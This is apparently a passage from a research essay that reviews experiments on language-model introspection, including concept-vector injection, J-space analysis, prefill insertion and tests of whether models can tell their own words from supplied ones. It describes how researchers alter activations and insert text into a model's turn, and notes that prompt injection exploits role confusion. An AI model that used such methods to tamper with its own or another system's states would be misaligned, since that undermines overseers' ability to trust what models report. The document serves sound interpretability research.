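Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials. Anthropic's released models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials without an injection. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 3 percent, still well below 20 percent.

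Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Even when Lindsey made random vectors as large as a concept vector at strength 8, the model noticed only 9 in 100. The explanation at the start of the prompt also mattered. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

### What would count as introspection

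Lindsey sets four conditions for calling a model's description of its own state introspective:

- The description must be accurate. Models often fail this, for instance by claiming knowledge they lack.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to is accurate but fails this condition.
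- The influence must be internal, without passing through text the model has already written. A model that infers from its own odd replies that a user has manipulated it fails this one.
- The model must represent the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose a vector pushes a model towards the word "love" just as it is completing the sentence "I am thinking about". It may write "love" without having recognised anything beforehand.

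Injection tests the second condition directly, because the researcher changes the state and sees whether the description changes. The rule about word order in the reply helps ensure that the third is met. The evidence for the fourth is indirect. A *bread* vector pushes the model towards "bread", but it isn't obvious why it would also push it towards "yes". To answer yes, the model seems to need an extra step that registers something about the vector, even if only that it doesn't belong. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not identify a representation that does this.

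Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that good performance alone cannot establish the fourth condition. They imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would detect injections reliably and depend on the internal state in the right way, but it would not represent that state as a state. They draw a comparison with computer programs, which all use the values in their memory, though only some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. To find out which kind a model is, researchers need cases where the two kinds would behave differently, and eventually evidence from inside the network.

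### A general shift towards "yes"

When Lindsey injected the same vectors and asked questions whose answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the model did not say "yes" more often. This is evidence against the most mundane explanation of the reports, that injections make a model agree with anything.

A much smaller model gave the opposite result. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B by comparing its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" before it picked a word. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "NO", it appeared to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3 percent accuracy. But those injections raised the score for "YES" by 3.19 when the question was about an injected thought and by 3.22 when it was about a plain falsehood. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 over 40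 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was entirely a shift towards "YES".

Hahami and colleagues then designed tasks where a preference for "yes" can't help. In one, they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. It answered correctly up to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. In another, they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, and the model picked the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. Both abilities disappeared when they injected the concept at later layers.

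So the model had usable information about an injection's location and strength. It didn't have to identify what had caused the disturbance, because the prompt had already stated that it was an injected thought. The success at early layers may also be less impressive than it seems, because activations at the first layer contain little more than the identity of the current word. An injection there is close to changing the word itself, so a model could pick out the affected sentence because it looked odd, as a reader spots a misprint.

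Results for large open-weight models fall between these. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in the 30 and 50 trials without one, and the injections barely changed the answers to most plain factual questions.

Qwen wrongly said yes more often when unrelated questions had the same introduction as the injection question. The researchers told Qwen that they would give it the sensation of having hands on half of the trials, then asked whether it had hands it could feel. Under one of the settings that worked best for detection, it said yes 29 percent of the time. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes in 16.3 percent of coherent replies. At those layers, it claimed to detect a real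 injection more often than it said yes to any of these absurd questions. Some of its "yes" answers therefore seem to reflect detection, but subtracting the rate for plain factual questions would not remove all of the bias.

Lederman and Mahowald also showed the injected model a conversation with another AI system and asked whether anyone had injected a thought into that system. At many layers, the model answered yes about as often as it did for itself, although it had no evidence about the other system. At some early layers, it answered yes much more often for itself, which they at first took as a sign that it had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in this interpretation because the question about the other system used a longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in that longer format, it also answered yes less often.

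### Noticing something without knowing what

When Qwen reported a detection but named a specific wrong concept, its answer was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases (74.8 percent). Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have been near misses, such as "cake" for *bread*.

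Three further experiments suggest that the models detect an injection first and come up with a name for it later.

In Qwen's replies, wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words. Correct names took longer, up to about 43 words when the injection was at layer 35. This is consistent with a model that gives a default answer unless the vector has acted long enough to steer it towards the right word.

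When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen reported an injection about as often as before. But with injections in the later layers, it mentioned the injected concept much less often.

Finally, they replaced the model's "Ok." with the concept itself, such as "Bread." Although the text now contained the answer, neither model claimed to detect an injection when there was none. When there was an injection, the added word helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. At layer 35, for example, Qwen's correct naming rate rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer.

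Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something is wrong but not what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice something about their own processing and then make up the details. The man with the bananas, by contrast, identified the content correctly but was wrong about its source.

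*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces a circuit in Gemma3-27B that would behave in roughly this way. Late in the network, some features (recurring patterns of activity that researchers can measure and change) push the model towards answering "no". These features, called gates, are active by default. Earlier layers contain hundreds of thousands of weaker features, called evidence carriers, which each respond to injections in certain directions. When enough evidence carriers are active, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes".

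To check that the gates matter, the researchers injected concepts but held the leading gates at their normal level. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they supplied the "yes" and asked only for the concept's name, holding the gates reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Naming must therefore rely largely on other parts of the network. The circuit is somewhat sensitive to content, since some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geology when the concept is *granite*. But their signals all feed into the same few gates, which would discard most of that information.

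For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, the researchers took the difference between the two concepts' vectors and injected it and its exact opposite separately. In 23.3 percent of pairs, the model reported a detection both times. If a single direction in the activations produced the "yes", at most one of the two injections should trigger it, so this result also counts against the idea that the whole effect is a shift towards "yes".

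### Unusual state or outside interference

A detector of unusual states would do well in the standard experiment because the model's state is unusual when the researcher injects a concept and normal otherwise. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, called "gaslight", in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nothing was added to the activations. A model that could recognise interference with its activations should say that these trials contain no injection.

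Four open-weight models often reported an injection anyway, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two kinds of influence. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect something unusual rather than an intervention on their activations. They could not test the models Lindsey used, so Claude Opus 4.1 might do better.

Another of Lindsey's experiments gives partial evidence that models can distinguish an injected concept from text they read. He injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it thought about. All the Claude models did both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the text. But a model could do both by using information from different places inside it, without tracking how that information got there. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the question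 to models that also process images.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a Qwen model's activations. In some runs they told the model this, and in others they told it, falsely, that they had retrained its weights to favour a concept. The model detected the injections about equally well either way, which suggests that it couldn't tell what kind of change they had made.

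### Detection inside a model that answers "no"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a stricter design than the original. They injected the concept vector only while the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, processed an earlier exchange, and removed it before asking about the injection. The model could therefore use only what it had stored from that exchange.

With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, so the replies gave almost no sign that the model had detected it. The researchers then applied the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as though that layer were the last. Signs of detection appeared after about layer 48 of 64, were strongest around layers 58 to 62, and faded sharply in the last two or three layers.

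The signal affected the model's answer when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9 percent with an injection, compared with 0.8 percent without one.

Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. For ordinary questions whose answer was no, injections tended to lower that ratio, so a general shift towards "yes" doesn't explain the increase.

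Post-training may suppress the reports, because it often teaches models to deny having thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this explanation. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false claims from 0 to 7.3 percent.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports the most negative result. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open-weight models, none larger than 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. The models scored an AUROC of 0.5007. AUROC is the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Yet a simple classifier trained on the activations of two of the models could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8 and 75 percent accuracy. One model always gave the same yes-or-no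 answer but expressed less confidence in it after an alteration.

A classifier can find traces of an alteration, as expected, but the traces alone don't show that the model has recognised anything. The hidden "yes" in Qwen is stronger evidence because it has the form of an answer to the question. But it depends heavily on wording. The document that helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, where guessing would give 50. Qwen's best score, 84 percent, came from a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", preceded by meaningless filler text. A model can answer that question from the concept's effect on it, without representing that anyone interfered.

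### What could count as a thought

In all these experiments, "thought" means whatever the researcher adds to the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises research that suggests a narrower meaning. It draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those processes can read.

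The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looks for something similar in Claude by finding activity that the model is in a position to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation $h_\ell$ at one position $t$ affects the final layer at that position and every later one, $t'$. They averaged the effect over a thousand prompts:

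$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and converts the result into word scores, giving a list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Each word has its own direction in the activations. Combinations of a few of these directions make up the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

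In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the J-space before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

They then split ordinary concept vectors, built with Lindsey's method, into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. Swapping along that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swaps of equal strength along the rest. In the injection experiment, the J-space part often made the model name the concept, while the rest seldom did, even at several times the strength.

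The injection experiment tested whether the model could name an injected thought, not whether it could detect one, because the researchers wrote the beginning of the reply, in which the model claims to have found an injected thought. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant".

On this evidence, a concept in the J-space could reasonably count as a model's thought, since the model can report it and reason with it. Most of a standard concept vector would then not be part of the thought, which might explain the apple answers. The larger part of the vector could make the model's state unusual enough to trigger a "yes", while too little reaches the J-space for the model to name the concept. Researchers could test this by injecting the J-space part and the rest separately and asking the original question, without supplying the claim that the model detected a thought.

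The J-space also contains something closer to an intrusive thought. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a topic while copying out a sentence, the topic appeared in the J-space less than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but more than when they never mentioned it. Words such as "damn" sometimes appeared alongside it. The unwanted concept came from the model's processing of the instruction rather than from an injection.

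Anthropic does not claim that any of this shows experience. The lens has limits, such as finding only concepts that correspond to a single token. One of the outside commentaries Anthropic invited, by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Attribution to another agent

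In the standard experiment, the prompt gives the model an explanation in advance for anything odd it detects, and that explanation is usually right. The patient gets no such warning and wrongly concludes, without prompting, that the thought is another person's.

The equivalent mistake for a model would be to attribute to someone else a concept that its own processing had produced. Models made no false claims in Lindsey's control trials, but this doesn't show that they avoid the mistake, because those trials contained no out-of-place concept to misattribute. The gaslight trials did contain one, and the models often got its source wrong. However, the prompt in those trials had raised the possibility of injection, and the concept did come from something a researcher wrote.

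A better test would leave injections out of the prompt. The researcher asks the model to pick a sport and keep it in mind while copying a sentence, and then to say what was on its mind and how it got there. The prompt is identical in every trial, and only the researcher's action differs. Suppose the model picks soccer:

| Researcher's action during the copying | Accurate answer | Mistaken answer |
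|---|---|---|
| None | "Soccer. I picked it." | "Soccer. Someone put it there." |
| Replaces soccer with rugby | "Rugby, but I didn't pick it." | "Rugby. I picked it." |
| Adds *volcanoes* | "Soccer, which I picked, and volcanoes, which I didn't." | "Soccer and volcanoes. I picked both." |

Only the mistake in the top row resembles thought insertion. In the other two, the model reports a concept the researcher injected as its own, much as a model can accept a prefilled word as its own after a matching concept is injected.

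Replacing soccer with rugby would also help distinguish a comparator from a detector of unusual states. Rugby is an ordinary answer, so a detector of unusual states should find little wrong, whereas a comparator with a record of the original choice should find a mismatch. Anthropic made its replacement at every position in the text, which could erase that record. The researcher would therefore have to start the replacement after the model has chosen.

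"I didn't pick it" still doesn't attribute the concept to another agent. To test for that, the researcher could repeat the trials with three introductions: one mentions a person who sometimes alters the model's activations, one mentions a faulty chip that sometimes does, and one mentions neither. The vector is the same each time, so the model couldn't use it to work out whether a person or a chip was responsible. If the model attributes the concept to a person only when the introduction mentions one, the attribution comes from the prompt. If it also does so when the introduction mentions a chip or gives no cause, it tends to explain strange states by other agents, a tendency none of these experiments has tested for.

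## Whether a model can tell its own words from what it was given

In a long conversation, a model has to distinguish what the user told it, what it wrote itself and what someone else wrote in its turn. If it confuses them, it may later treat its own mistake as a fact from the user. Psychologists have studied the same ability in people since the early 1980s under the name reality monitoring, and researchers have begun to adapt their experiments for language models.

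### How people judge where a memory came from

According to the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the concept in 1981. As background, Johnson explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that people use general knowledge to make sense of what they read and hear, so they may remember things nobody told them. She wondered what keeps everyone out of "a dysfunctional land of fabrication".

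Johnson and Raye proposed that people judge a memory's source by its sensory detail and its traces of mental effort. Someone trying to recall whether they locked the door may remember the stiffness of the key, which suggests that they locked it. If they remember only deciding to lock it, they may not have done it. *Monitoring what is real* describes two ways of making this judgement. A person may weigh all the features of the memory, or match it against similar earlier memories. People mostly do this quickly and automatically, but take more care when a mistake would be serious.

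If people infer the source in this way, they should more easily mistake an imagined object for a real one when it resembles something they saw. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that subjects more often claimed to have seen an imagined object if it looked like, or was related in meaning to, an object they had seen. The errors also increased with the number of similar objects. If memories carried reliable labels for their source, the other objects a person saw shouldn't affect these judgments.

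### Reality monitoring and hallucinations

*Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations* describes a typical experiment. Patients see 16 words on a screen, one at a time, each preceded by an instruction to listen to the word or to imagine hearing it. Immediately afterwards, they go through a list of 24 words, 8 of them new, and say whether they heard each word, imagined it or had not encountered it before. A patient who says they heard a word they had imagined makes an externalising error. If a hallucinated voice is the patient's own inner speech, mistaken for somebody else's, patients who hear voices should make more of these errors than patients who don't.

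On average, patients who hallucinate are more likely than other patients to attribute their own thoughts or words to an outside source. *Externalizing biases and hallucinations in source-monitoring, self-monitoring and signal detection studies* (Brookwell, Bentall and Varese, 2013) combined 15 studies that compared 240 patients who hallucinated with 249 who did not, and found a moderate to large difference. The effect was about the same size for emotional and neutral material, so patients don't seem to externalise only what upsets them.

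Damiani, Donadeo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Source Monitoring subtypes and their relation to psychosis*, found that people with psychosis did worse than healthy people on source monitoring overall, by 0.46 standard deviations. But patients with and without hallucinations differed only in externalising errors (by 0.41) and in errors about imagined and auditory items (0.50 and 0.28). If one group had a generally poorer memory, the groups would probably have differed on the other measures too.

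The individual studies are weak, though. *Measurement practices in hallucinations research* calls their findings inconsistent and notes that the clinical studies in Brookwell and colleagues' analysis had a median of 30 participants. A sample that small gives a reasonably precise estimate only if the true correlation is around 0.70, which would be very high for psychology. The evidence from healthy people is also mixed. Brookwell and colleagues found a similar bias in those prone to hallucinations, but *Testing continuum models of psychosis* reports that healthy people prone to hearing voices made no more externalising errors than others. Both groups were more likely to attribute their own words to the experimenter than to claim the experimenter's words as their own, so some tendency to externalise is normal.

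The task also differs from the symptom in timing, because a voice seems to be speaking now, whereas people doing the task judge words from a few minutes earlier. Signal detection tasks, in which people judge each item as it occurs, are closer to the symptom, and Brookwell and colleagues found the bias in those tasks too.

Brain studies support this too. According to *Reality monitoring impairment in schizophrenia reflects specific prefrontal cortex dysfunction*, studies have repeatedly found activity in an area at the front of the brain when healthy people do reality monitoring tasks, and two studies found less activity there in patients. *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain* (153 participants) reports that a fold in the same general region tends to be shorter in patients who hallucinate. Each centimetre less was associated with a 19.9 percent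 higher likelihood of hallucinations, whichever sense they involved. These are correlations, and a short fold could lead to hallucinations without affecting reality monitoring.

The scoring is the most useful part of this work for research on models. Psychologists count how often people label their own words "heard" separately from how often they label heard words their own, because calling everything "heard" and guessing at random need different explanations.

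### Labels and roles

Chat transcripts label who wrote each part, but models use these labels less than one might expect. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, trained models to tell the developer's instructions from the user's text. The models often relied on two shortcuts, the type of task and how close the text was to the beginning. Both usually work, since the developer's instructions normally come first. More varied training examples weakened the shortcuts, but this approach tended to become an endless series of patches. It helped more to alter the position numbers a model receives with its tokens so that they also marked the boundary between roles.

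Models also judge who is speaking partly by style, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Johnson and Raye's theory fits models surprisingly well in this respect, because models infer the source from the qualities of the text even though the input already labels it.

### Recognising one's own writing

If a model uses style to identify who is speaking, it might also use style to recognise its own writing. Lindsey cites conflicting findings: one group found that models had some ability to pick out their own text, while another found that they simply chose whichever answer they thought best. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment that identified a "self-recognition" vector in a small Llama model. Adding the vector made the model claim to have written a text, and subtracting it made the model deny it, regardless of who wrote the text. The model therefore has an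 internal state that controls whether it claims authorship, but the experiment doesn't establish how often its claims are correct.

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, got the most negative result. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each model then judged whether it had written each text. A model that always denied authorship would be right 90 percent of the time, but average accuracy was 82.1 percent for the short texts and 72.3 percent for the long ones. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they did about as well as chance. For the long texts, 97.7 percent of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written 40 percent of the texts. The models' reasoning linked good writing with those two families. Some of the failure may be due to caution, since GPT-5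 reasoned in one case that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea".

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B claimed 85 to 88 percent of its own one-sentence news summaries and almost none of the human ones. Llama probably did better than Bai and colleagues' models because it mainly had to separate its text from a journalist's, while theirs had to separate their own text from that of nine other chatbots, which write much alike. Llama was just as ready to claim summaries by its base model, which it had not written in its present form but could have. This supports the prediction that a model will accept someone else's words if they are close enough to what it would have said.

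G. also had Llama write summaries in various personas and then asked the default Assistant whether it had written them. The Assistant claimed 89 percent of the librarian's summaries but only 5 percent of the pirate's, although the same network had written both, so "me" in its answers evidently referred to a character. The results for other personas were stranger, with the pirate claiming 97 percent of the dragon's summaries and the dragon claiming only 30 percent of the pirate's.

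To explain this, G. measured entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. It is low when one continuation seems nearly certain and high when many seem possible. If $H_e(x)$ is the average entropy while the model reads text $x$ as persona $e$, the best predictor of whether a distinctive persona would claim the text was

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{Assistant}}(x) - H_e(x)$$

The pirate persona seems to claim whatever it reads as its own with more confidence than the Assistant would, including text written by the dragon persona. G. tried 22 other personas in place of the Assistant in this formula, and none worked as well across the distinctive personas. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not trace the mechanism inside the network.

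In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise their own words within a conversation. They collected everyday choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those on which a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted a passage favouring the other option into the model's turn and asked the model whether any of its earlier text came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 percent of the inserted passages, depending on where they were placed, and none of its own.

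The researchers also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. In 32 to 40 percent of trials, the two measures did not match. Opus 4.5 might return to indie games while maintaining that it had written the praise of blockbusters, or disown the praise and still choose blockbusters. The two responses seem to depend on different cues. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models disowned it much more often but did not consistently return to their own preference more often. Whether they returned depended most on whether the passage contradicted that preference.

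In transcripts of coding work, some models were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than unsuccessful ones. Opus 4.5 correctly said that it had not written another model's messages, citing hidden formatting tags that the test software had left in them. Any reader who could see the tags could have reached the same conclusion.

*AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' awareness, uses the term "amnesic authorship attribution" for when a model recognises its own text by the style, which requires no memory of having written it.

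### The word-pair experiment

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted the psychologists' task more directly. They tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two Llama models, using word pairs from an earlier experiment on people. In half the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to generate the second. It then labeled the second word external or internal and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

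In the first experiment, the model answered questions about the sources of each pair immediately, in the same turn or a later turn of the same trial. In the second, it worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs before answering any of these questions. The delayed figures are averages over the six models.

| When the model judged the source | Own words correct | Supplied words correct |
|---|---|---|
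| Within the same trial | 100% | From about chance to 100% |
| After a block of pairs, no feedback | 38% | 76% |
| After a block of pairs, with feedback | 57% | 57% |

Ranjan and colleagues attribute the perfect score to the word still being in the recent text. The score is also less impressive because the models leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would get every one of its own words right. The smallest Gemma correctly identified only 47.9 percent of supplied words when the steps came in separate turns. Llama 3.3 70B, however, identified 94.4 percent of supplied words when everything happened in one turn and all of them across several turns, so it could tell its own words from supplied ones.

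Copying errors complicate the results for supplied words. The smallest Gemma failed to reproduce the supplied word in 63.2 percent of single-turn trials. If it received "butter" and wrote "jam", "internal" is arguably the right answer. Ranjan and colleagues found these errors to be the strongest predictor of wrong answers about the source in the first experiment. Copying errors accounted for much less after a delay, when models often got the source wrong even for words they had copied correctly.

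After the delay, the models seem to have forgotten their own words and remembered the user's. Ranjan and colleagues see this as support for Johnson and Raye, on the grounds that supplied words leave richer perceptual traces. I would be slower to conclude that, since their own analysis suggests a simpler explanation. If $F_o$ is the share of its own words that a model calls internal and $F_s$ the share of supplied words that it calls internal, its ability to tell them apart is

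$$d' = z(F_o) - z(F_s)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that says "external" to 70 percent of all words, whatever their source, scores 70 percent on supplied words and 30 percent on its own, and its $d'$ is zero. Without feedback, most of the models had a $d'$ near zero. Their default answer had changed from "internal" to "external", and they had little idea which word was which.

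Llama 3.3 70B was again the exception, with a $d'$ of about 2.0 after 10 pairs and 1.6 after 20. Telling it after each answer whether it was right raised its $d'$ after 10 pairs to 2.3, but it then tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The same feedback led the smallest Gemma to call its own words external and supplied words internal more often than not.

A person in this experiment can't look back at earlier words, but a model usually can because the whole conversation remains in its context. Both kinds of word appear in the model's own turns, but only a supplied word also appears in the user's message just before. A model could answer every question by checking the right message, so its errors resemble those of someone who doesn't check their notes. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default, so if a longer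 conversation exceeded it, the model may not have had access to the earliest pairs.

### Seen or thought

An injected concept isn't written down anywhere, so a model can't find its source by looking back. *Did I See It or Think It?*, by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, uses this fact to test six models that process images and text. The researchers showed each model a plain gray image or a picture of an object, and in some trials injected an unrelated concept while the model wrote its reply. The model had to name the main object it saw, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name that thought. An answer counted as correct only if the model reported the injection, named the concept and did not also list it as something it saw.

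Gemma 3 27B did this in 35 percent of trials with a gray image. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one. When given the same injections but asked only for the first word that came to mind, it named the concept about 3 percent of the time. So asking about thoughts drew out information that steering alone did not. None of the other models showed this advantage.

When a picture of an object replaced the gray image, the rate fell from 35 percent to 3. The model still usually named the object correctly, but it noticed the injection in only 15 percent of trials, down from 45. The researchers then replaced the internal states for the picture with those for a gray image, starting at different layers. Starting at layer 15 or earlier restored the correct reports, but starting at layer 25 or later didn't. The picture therefore interferes through information that the model reads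 between layers 15 and 25.

Stronger injections changed the source that the model reported. At half the standard strength, the model never listed the concept as something it saw. It did so in 23 percent of trials with a gray image at the standard strength, and in 51 percent at twice that strength. This resembles the human error of taking a vivid image for a real one, and Claude Opus 4.1's description of a speck of dust. But the comparison with vividness may be too generous, because the vectors came from text and a stronger one doesn't obviously contain more visual detail. It may just make the model more likely to use the word in whatever it writes next, and "seen" was the first item on the form.

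The wording of the prompt had effects just as large. Removing the sentence stating that an injected thought is separate from the image lowered correct reports from 35 to 10 percent, and the model listed the concept under "seen" in 65 percent of trials. Asking about the injection before the image reduced correct reports to zero, but the model still had the information, since adding a vector that favours "yes" raised them to 39 percent. With a different introduction, the same vector produced more "yes" answers, but the model still listed the concept under "seen". A missing report can therefore mean either that the model had the information but did not report it, or that it attributed the injected concept to the image.

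The position of the injection also mattered. When the researchers injected visual concept vectors at the positions that hold the image, Gemma reported seeing the object in up to 62 percent of trials and almost never reported an injection. When they injected random vectors, which represent nothing in particular, at the same positions, it reported an injection in up to 46 percent of trials. Gemma seems to treat activity at those positions as sight if it makes sense and otherwise as interference, which is reasonable because those positions normally receive only images.

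The effect also appears in ordinary descriptions. With an injection at the image positions, 87 percent of Gemma's captions for real photographs mentioned an object that was not listed for them. When the prompt asked directly whether the object was there, "yes" answers rose only from 7 percent to between 12 and 19 percent. A developer who tested only with yes-or-no questions would miss most of these false sightings.

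The opposite error, in which a model attributes its own idea to somebody else, is closer to thought insertion. With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 percent of pictures of objects when the researchers had injected nothing. The thoughts it reported were its own associations, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. Here too, however, the prompt had suggested injection as the explanation.

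Nobody has reported testing whether Henkel and Franklin's finding about similar objects holds for these models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues paired each picture with an unrelated concept. If Gemma judges sources as people do, it should report seeing an injected fork more often when shown a picture of a spoon than when shown a picture of a zebra.

### Disowning a word

Lindsey tested whether a model ever uses its earlier internal states to decide if it meant to say something. He showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before it could answer, he inserted a random word, such as "bread", as its response. He then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

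The model could have judged from the text alone, so Lindsey kept the text the same and injected the concept *bread* into the activations before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as its own and made up a reason for thinking of it. In the bread example, the reason was so odd that the model backed away from it.

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a prefilled word, and counted how often the model called the word unintentional. Compared with injecting a random concept or none, injecting the matching concept reduced this rate most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and by smaller amounts in many other models. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model. Injecting at the layer about two thirds of the way through, which had been best for detecting injected thoughts, had no such effect, so the two abilities probably rely on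 different mechanisms.

When Lindsey injected *bread* only while the model read his follow-up question, the denials didn't fall in the same way. This rules out the explanation that the vector simply made the model more likely to stand by the word "bread". He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the injection hadn't replaced what it read.

The language model seems to check a word against something it computed earlier, as in the comparator model of movement. But this check can fail, because in the trials where the language model accepted the word, Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention. Claiming a foreign word as its own is the reverse of thought insertion.

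Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied when this check happens. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and prefilled the answer with "Haggis is". When asked whether someone else had written the beginning, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five subjects, including foods, sports and art forms. In other runs, they let it finish the answer, then replaced the activations stored for the user's message with those from a message that asked it to describe haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, the same kind of replacement could also make it report a prefill that had never happened.

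The swap works even after the answer is complete, so the model must make the comparison when it gives its verdict. G. and Lindsey think it compares the answer with a stored intention. But the swapped activations also contain the question, and a model that finds a request to describe haggis there will judge "Haggis is" a sensible opening, whatever it had intended. Lindsey's earlier test is stronger on this point because the sentence stayed the same and the model could still read it.

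They also found a second kind of recognition that doesn't appear in what the model says. Five chat models each had lower entropy when reading their own replies than when reading other models' replies to the same questions. The base version of Llama showed no such gap. Part of this effect comes from an internal measure of how surprising the last token was. To test whether the verdict about prefills uses the same signal, they applied only the part of the swap that lay along the directions for surprise and entropy. This didn't change the verdict, and the remaining part reproduced the swap's full effect. A model can therefore respond differently to its own words without being able to report whose they are, which may be why Opus 4.5 so often returned to its own preference without disowning the inserted passage.

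### Rereading and remembering

Suppose a model gives "bread" a 5 percent chance of being the next word. In one run, the software picks it. In another, a researcher types it. The text is the same in both runs, and because a model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text, they are the same too. Nothing inside the model records who chose the word, so the model could correctly say who did in both runs only by luck. It can at most recover how likely it was to write "bread". By contrast, people's memories of speaking and of listening differ at least on average, and Johnson and Raye's theory relies on that difference.

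A high score on a source-monitoring test doesn't show whether the model worked out the likelihood of the words afresh from the text or read a prediction it had stored earlier. A simple first check is to give the same transcript to a different model. If the second model identifies the prefilled words equally well, the text was enough to identify them. If it does worse, the original model has some advantage, but that could be familiarity with its own style.

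To go further, researchers have to change the stored state without changing the text. They could combine the haggis experiment with the swap of soccer for rugby in Anthropic's work on the J-space. They would ask the model to think of a food, and it might answer "pizza". They would then replace the pizza direction with the haggis direction in the activations stored for the question. After checking that the model can still repeat the question, they would ask whether it meant to say "pizza". The text is unchanged, so "pizza" is still a good answer to the question. The model should therefore say yes if it relies on the text and no if it relies on its earlier intention.

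## Whether one persona can lack knowledge that another has

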